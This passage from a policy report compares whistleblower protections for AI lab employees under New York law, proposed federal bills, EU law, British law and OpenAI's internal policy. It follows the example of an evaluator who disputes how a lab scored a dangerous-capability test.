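New York protects more people than California does, under a law that is not specific to AI. Section 740 of its Labor Law covers current and former employees and individual contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI notes that such a danger can include serious harm to one person.

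An evaluator in a lab's New York office could therefore report her concern to a public body without estimating whether more than 50 people might die. She would first have to make a good-faith effort to notify her employer, unless an exception applied, such as the one for imminent and serious danger. If the lab dismissed her, a court could order it to reinstate her and pay her lost wages, plus punitive damages if it had acted wilfully. Because the section mainly covers retaliation, she might still need the public-policy defence if the lab sued her for breach of contract.

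New York also has a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which is due to take effect in January 2027. It does not appear to contain separate whistleblower protections, but once it takes effect, employees who report that a lab has broken the Act's rules can rely on section 740.

### Proposals in Congress

No U.S. federal law specifically protects employees who report AI dangers. The leading proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025. The Senate referred it to its labour committee, and it does not appear to have gone further.

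The bill would protect a report that a company has failed to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign country or someone else steal a model. According to Bullock and Arnold, an employee could report to appropriate government officials or inside the company, but not to the media or a watchdog group. No contract could waive these rights. The lawyers writing in Bloomberg Government say an employee who proved retaliation could get her job back, along with lost pay, damages and legal fees.

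Tech Policy Press points out that courts applying the same standard to government employees have not required a catastrophe. The evaluator could therefore probably meet it more easily than California's threshold. Besides reporting that the lab used the wrong average, she would need to explain how the model could hurt people and why the lab's response was inadequate.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the bill might not protect evaluators whom a lab contracts to test its models, or employees who report violations of state AI law. The second gap would be surprising, since most American law on frontier AI comes from the states. Commentators also disagree about contractors in general. The lawyers in Bloomberg Government say that the bill covers them, while Tech Policy Press describes their inclusion as an improvement in a later version.

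Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed that later version in June 2026 as an amendment to the defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so this gave the protections their best chance of a vote. There is no sign that they had become law by early December. A House subcommittee separately proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents in the Department of Defense, which would protect some disclosures, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). The programme concerns the department's own use of AI, so it would probably not help the evaluator.

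The draft Great American AI Act could give lab employees new protections but remove existing ones. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft includes whistleblower protections but could override three state laws on frontier developers. In July, two of the draft's sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced part of it as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has no section on whistleblowers, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee.

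The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for anyone to report a critical safety incident to the Department of Commerce. A disputed test score is not an incident under the bill's definition, so the evaluator would have no obvious reason to use this channel. The bill would not prohibit her employer from retaliating if she did.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. California could probably keep its ban on retaliation, which is not clearly in any of those categories, and the bill explicitly exempts laws that apply to all employers, such as section 1102.5. But if SB 53's transparency rules were blocked, employees would lose the chance to report violations of them. SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them, while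 the FRONTIER Act would penalise false statements only in certain documents, such as the report that a company publishes with a new model, its registration with the government, and the largest developers' replies to outside assessments. In the report on a new model, the company would also have to know that the statement was inaccurate or misleading, so an honest but unreasonable summary of the evaluator's test may violate SB 53 but would not violate the federal rule on those reports.

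### Europe

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. It applies to contractors, former employees and job applicants as well as current staff. The person reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach of EU law.

An AI lab employee in the EU can report inside the company, to a national authority or to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets the office's staff exchange messages with the sender. An employee in San Francisco could also use the tool, but she would struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer.

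The evaluator's test might breach European law even though her managers acted honestly. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and to assess and reduce serious risks. If specialists agree that a weapons test should allow repeated attempts, a lab that looked only at the average may have failed that duty. The Directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules without technically breaking them.

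An employee who reports to the right body and reasonably believes that the information is necessary to reveal a breach is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement. If the company later dismisses her, it must prove that it had another justification. These rules come from the Directive, which each member state implements through its own law.

Europe also protects some people who go to the press, which SB 53 does not. An employee may make a breach public in these circumstances:

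- She has reported to an authority, directly or after reporting internally, and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time allowed, usually three months.
- She reasonably believes that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest.
- She reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or is unlikely to work, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

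OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) summarises these rules for its European staff, but makes the first condition look easier to meet than it is. According to the policy, public disclosure may be protected after an employee has reported "internally and/or to a competent authority" without result. Under the Directive, an internal report alone is not enough. An employee who complained to her manager, heard nothing for three months and then went to a newspaper could lose her protection unless one of the other conditions applied.

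### Britain

Google DeepMind's London staff can report a danger without alleging a breach of law. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered and that her disclosure is in the public interest. She can tell her employer or her lawyer. She can also tell a "prescribed person", a body the government has officially listed for a particular subject, if she reasonably believes that her concern falls within that subject and that her allegation is substantially true.

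That list does not appear to include any body for AI safety, not even the government's own AI Security Institute. The closest match may be the Health and Safety Executive, whose entry covers dangers to the public from people's work. But it mostly deals with workplaces such as factories and building sites, and would need outside experts to judge whether a model can help make a pathogen. Members of Parliament can also receive reports, but only on subjects that the list assigns to another body.

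The word "likely" is also a problem. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), an employment appeal tribunal held that "likely" in a neighbouring part of the Act means probable, not merely possible. If a tribunal applied that reading to the evaluator, she would have to believe that the model would probably endanger someone, but she may think there is a 2 percent chance of a disaster that kills thousands. California's wording, "foreseeable and material risk", fits such a concern much better.

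British law can protect a disclosure to almost anyone, including an outside safety organisation, if the problem is exceptionally serious, the worker is not acting for personal gain, and it is reasonable to tell that recipient. A tribunal would decide this only after the disclosure, so the worker could not count on being protected. If the worker lost their job and won their case, compensation would be uncapped.

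The table compares the laws when the danger itself may be lawful.

| Law | Who can use it | What she must reasonably believe | Main outside recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees who deal with critical safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Attorney general, federal authorities |
| New York, section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Public bodies |
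| Federal AI whistleblower bill (not law) | Employees; commentators differ on contractors | A failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Appropriate government officials |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Almost anyone who learns of the problem through work | A breach of EU law or conduct that defeats its purpose | National authorities, AI Office |
| Britain, Employment Rights Act | Employees and many other workers | Health or safety is likely to be endangered | Prescribed persons, and others in serious cases |

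### What company policies add

Companies can accept a wider range of concerns than the law requires. OpenAI was the first frontier lab to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, and expanded it from 3 pages to 13 in January 2026. The new policy defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. It has no threshold of 50 casualties, and its examples include gaps in testing before a launch, so it clearly covers the evaluator's complaint.

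She can raise it with colleagues, take it to the company's compliance team or use an anonymous reporting line. Compliance staff consult specialists and may refer the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee. The review is meant to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. That suits her case well, since she thinks executives are misinformed about the test. But under the policy, the review is not a formal investigation, and the reviewers can close the matter if they find that the right people were involved.

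The published deadlines are also less useful to her than they look. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days. Under the separate procedure for safety concerns, the compliance team commits only to telling an anonymous reporter when it has finished, with no deadline. If the launch is two weeks away, the answer could come too late.

OpenAI staff may also report to outside authorities without telling the company first. Its policy names the SEC, California's attorney general and Congress, though SB 53 may not cover reports to Congress. The policy specifically mentions "reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues". OpenAI would find it awkward to sue an employee for doing what its own policy permits, but a court might not treat every promise in the policy as binding.

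OpenAI does not extend this permission to private groups. Its policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, and the company alleged roughly that when it dismissed three safety researchers in October. When it published the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it said remained prohibited except in legally protected disclosures. An employee who wants to explain a flawed test to an outside specialist may have to reveal trade secrets to do so.

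In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the revision significantly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations for the earlier version. AIWI praised the separate category for safety concerns and the larger role for compliance staff, but found that the policy did not mention several duties under SB 53, including monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, and a yearly notice of employees' rights. OpenAI may do these things anyway, but employees cannot tell from the policy whether it does, how they can appeal, or how independent the compliance team is from the executives whose decisions it may have to question.

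AIWI noted that OpenAI's anonymous line is open to all staff, so the company may be treating everyone as a covered employee. That would remove the uncertainty about who can use the internal channel, but a court might still not protect an engineer outside the safety team who went to the attorney general.

According to AIWI, OpenAI's policy was still the most complete published by any frontier lab as of late January 2026. Anthropic had published a policy for reporting failures to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. That policy is narrower, because the evaluator's lab might have kept every commitment and still chosen a poor way to score a test. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published nothing comparable, so a researcher choosing between job offers could not check whether their internal rules were good.

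AIWI also warns that internal reports can be risky, citing research that over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported internally. Most whistleblowers probably report internally first, so this figure does not prove that doing so is more dangerous. A more practical concern is that the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the SEC's whistleblower programme, protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, as the Supreme Court has ruled. If the evaluator suspects that the lab has also misled investors, an internal complaint alone would not give her that protection.

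### Asking a private expert

Before she reports to anyone, the evaluator may want to know whether other specialists share her concern. Her colleagues may have an interest in the launch, and government officials may know less about testing than she does. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion for people in this position. An employee asks a question anonymously through a secure platform and is supposed to leave out confidential information. AIWI and the employee then choose independent experts together to answer it.

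An employee could ask an outside expert, "Can a model's average score hide a dangerous ability that a persistent user would find?" The expert can answer from general knowledge by explaining the arithmetic, pointing her to published testing methods and telling her when repeated attempts matter less, for example when users cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one. She should not ask, "Our new model scored 15 percent on the pathogen test. Should we have reported 80?" That question reveals an unpublished result and perhaps which lab she works for.

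Even a general question may let an expert guess who is asking and why, for example if only one lab has just announced a test of its model for biological weapons risk. To make this less likely, the employee could wait a few weeks or ask about a different kind of test with the same statistical problem.

A general answer may not be enough, since without the raw results the expert cannot check whether the attempts were independent or whether the model's successes would work in a laboratory. The employee has little legal protection if she shares those results. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill includes private experts among its recipients. British law might protect her in an exceptionally serious case, and European law might if she meets the conditions for going public.

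A lawyer may be able to help the evaluator consult a biologist in confidence. American courts sometimes extend attorney-client privilege to a specialist whom a lawyer needs in order to understand a client, following *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 case about an accountant. The lawyer could hire the biologist on that basis, and a court might then refuse to make either the lawyer or the biologist reveal the conversation. But privilege would not stop the lab from dismissing the evaluator if it found out, and the trade secret immunity requires a suspected violation of law. She should talk to the lawyer before she shows anyone a document.

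### Should vetted evaluators be able to receive reports?

Legislators could solve part of this problem by adding approved outside organisations that test models to the list of recipients. Such an organisation could tell within hours whether the evaluator's complaint about repeated attempts was serious, while California's attorney general would probably have to find an expert first. LawAI says the state's agencies still need specialist knowledge to judge reports like hers.

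The objection to adding recipients is that each one could leak secrets. An evaluator's staff may later join a competitor, and a small nonprofit may have weaker computer security than a lab. Bullock and Arnold approve of the federal bill's narrow list of recipients because it helps protect trade secrets. The objection would be justified against a protected right to tell any group that calls itself a safety organisation.

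The objection is much weaker when the evaluator already has the lab's secrets. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verification organisation. To get a licence, the organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It could see unredacted records and speak to staff, and the lab could impose reasonable security rules to protect its trade secrets. The organisation would have to report to the government and the lab at the same time, at least every six months, and tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend the model's use or development, a power that California's attorney general does not have when a danger breaks no law.

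Such an organisation would be a very good recipient for the evaluator's concern because it could inspect the raw results inside the lab, so she would not have to copy anything. But the bill only gives the organisation access to staff. It does not prohibit the lab from dismissing an employee for what she tells the organisation, or protect her if she volunteers information the organisation did not ask for.

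A narrow rule would fill that gap without creating many new security risks. It would let an employee speak freely to a licensed organisation that her lab had already hired, but only about the risks the organisation was reviewing, and only through a system that both the organisation and the government had approved. The organisation would have to keep her name from the lab and report any serious danger that the lab did not fix.

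Labs might respond by giving their evaluators less access, but the bill would fine a lab up to $1 million a day for withholding what its evaluator reasonably needs. The lab would still choose and pay the evaluator, which is a harder problem because the evaluator may be tempted to dismiss an employee's concern as a misunderstanding. The employee should therefore be able to take the same report to the government at any time, even before the evaluator answers.
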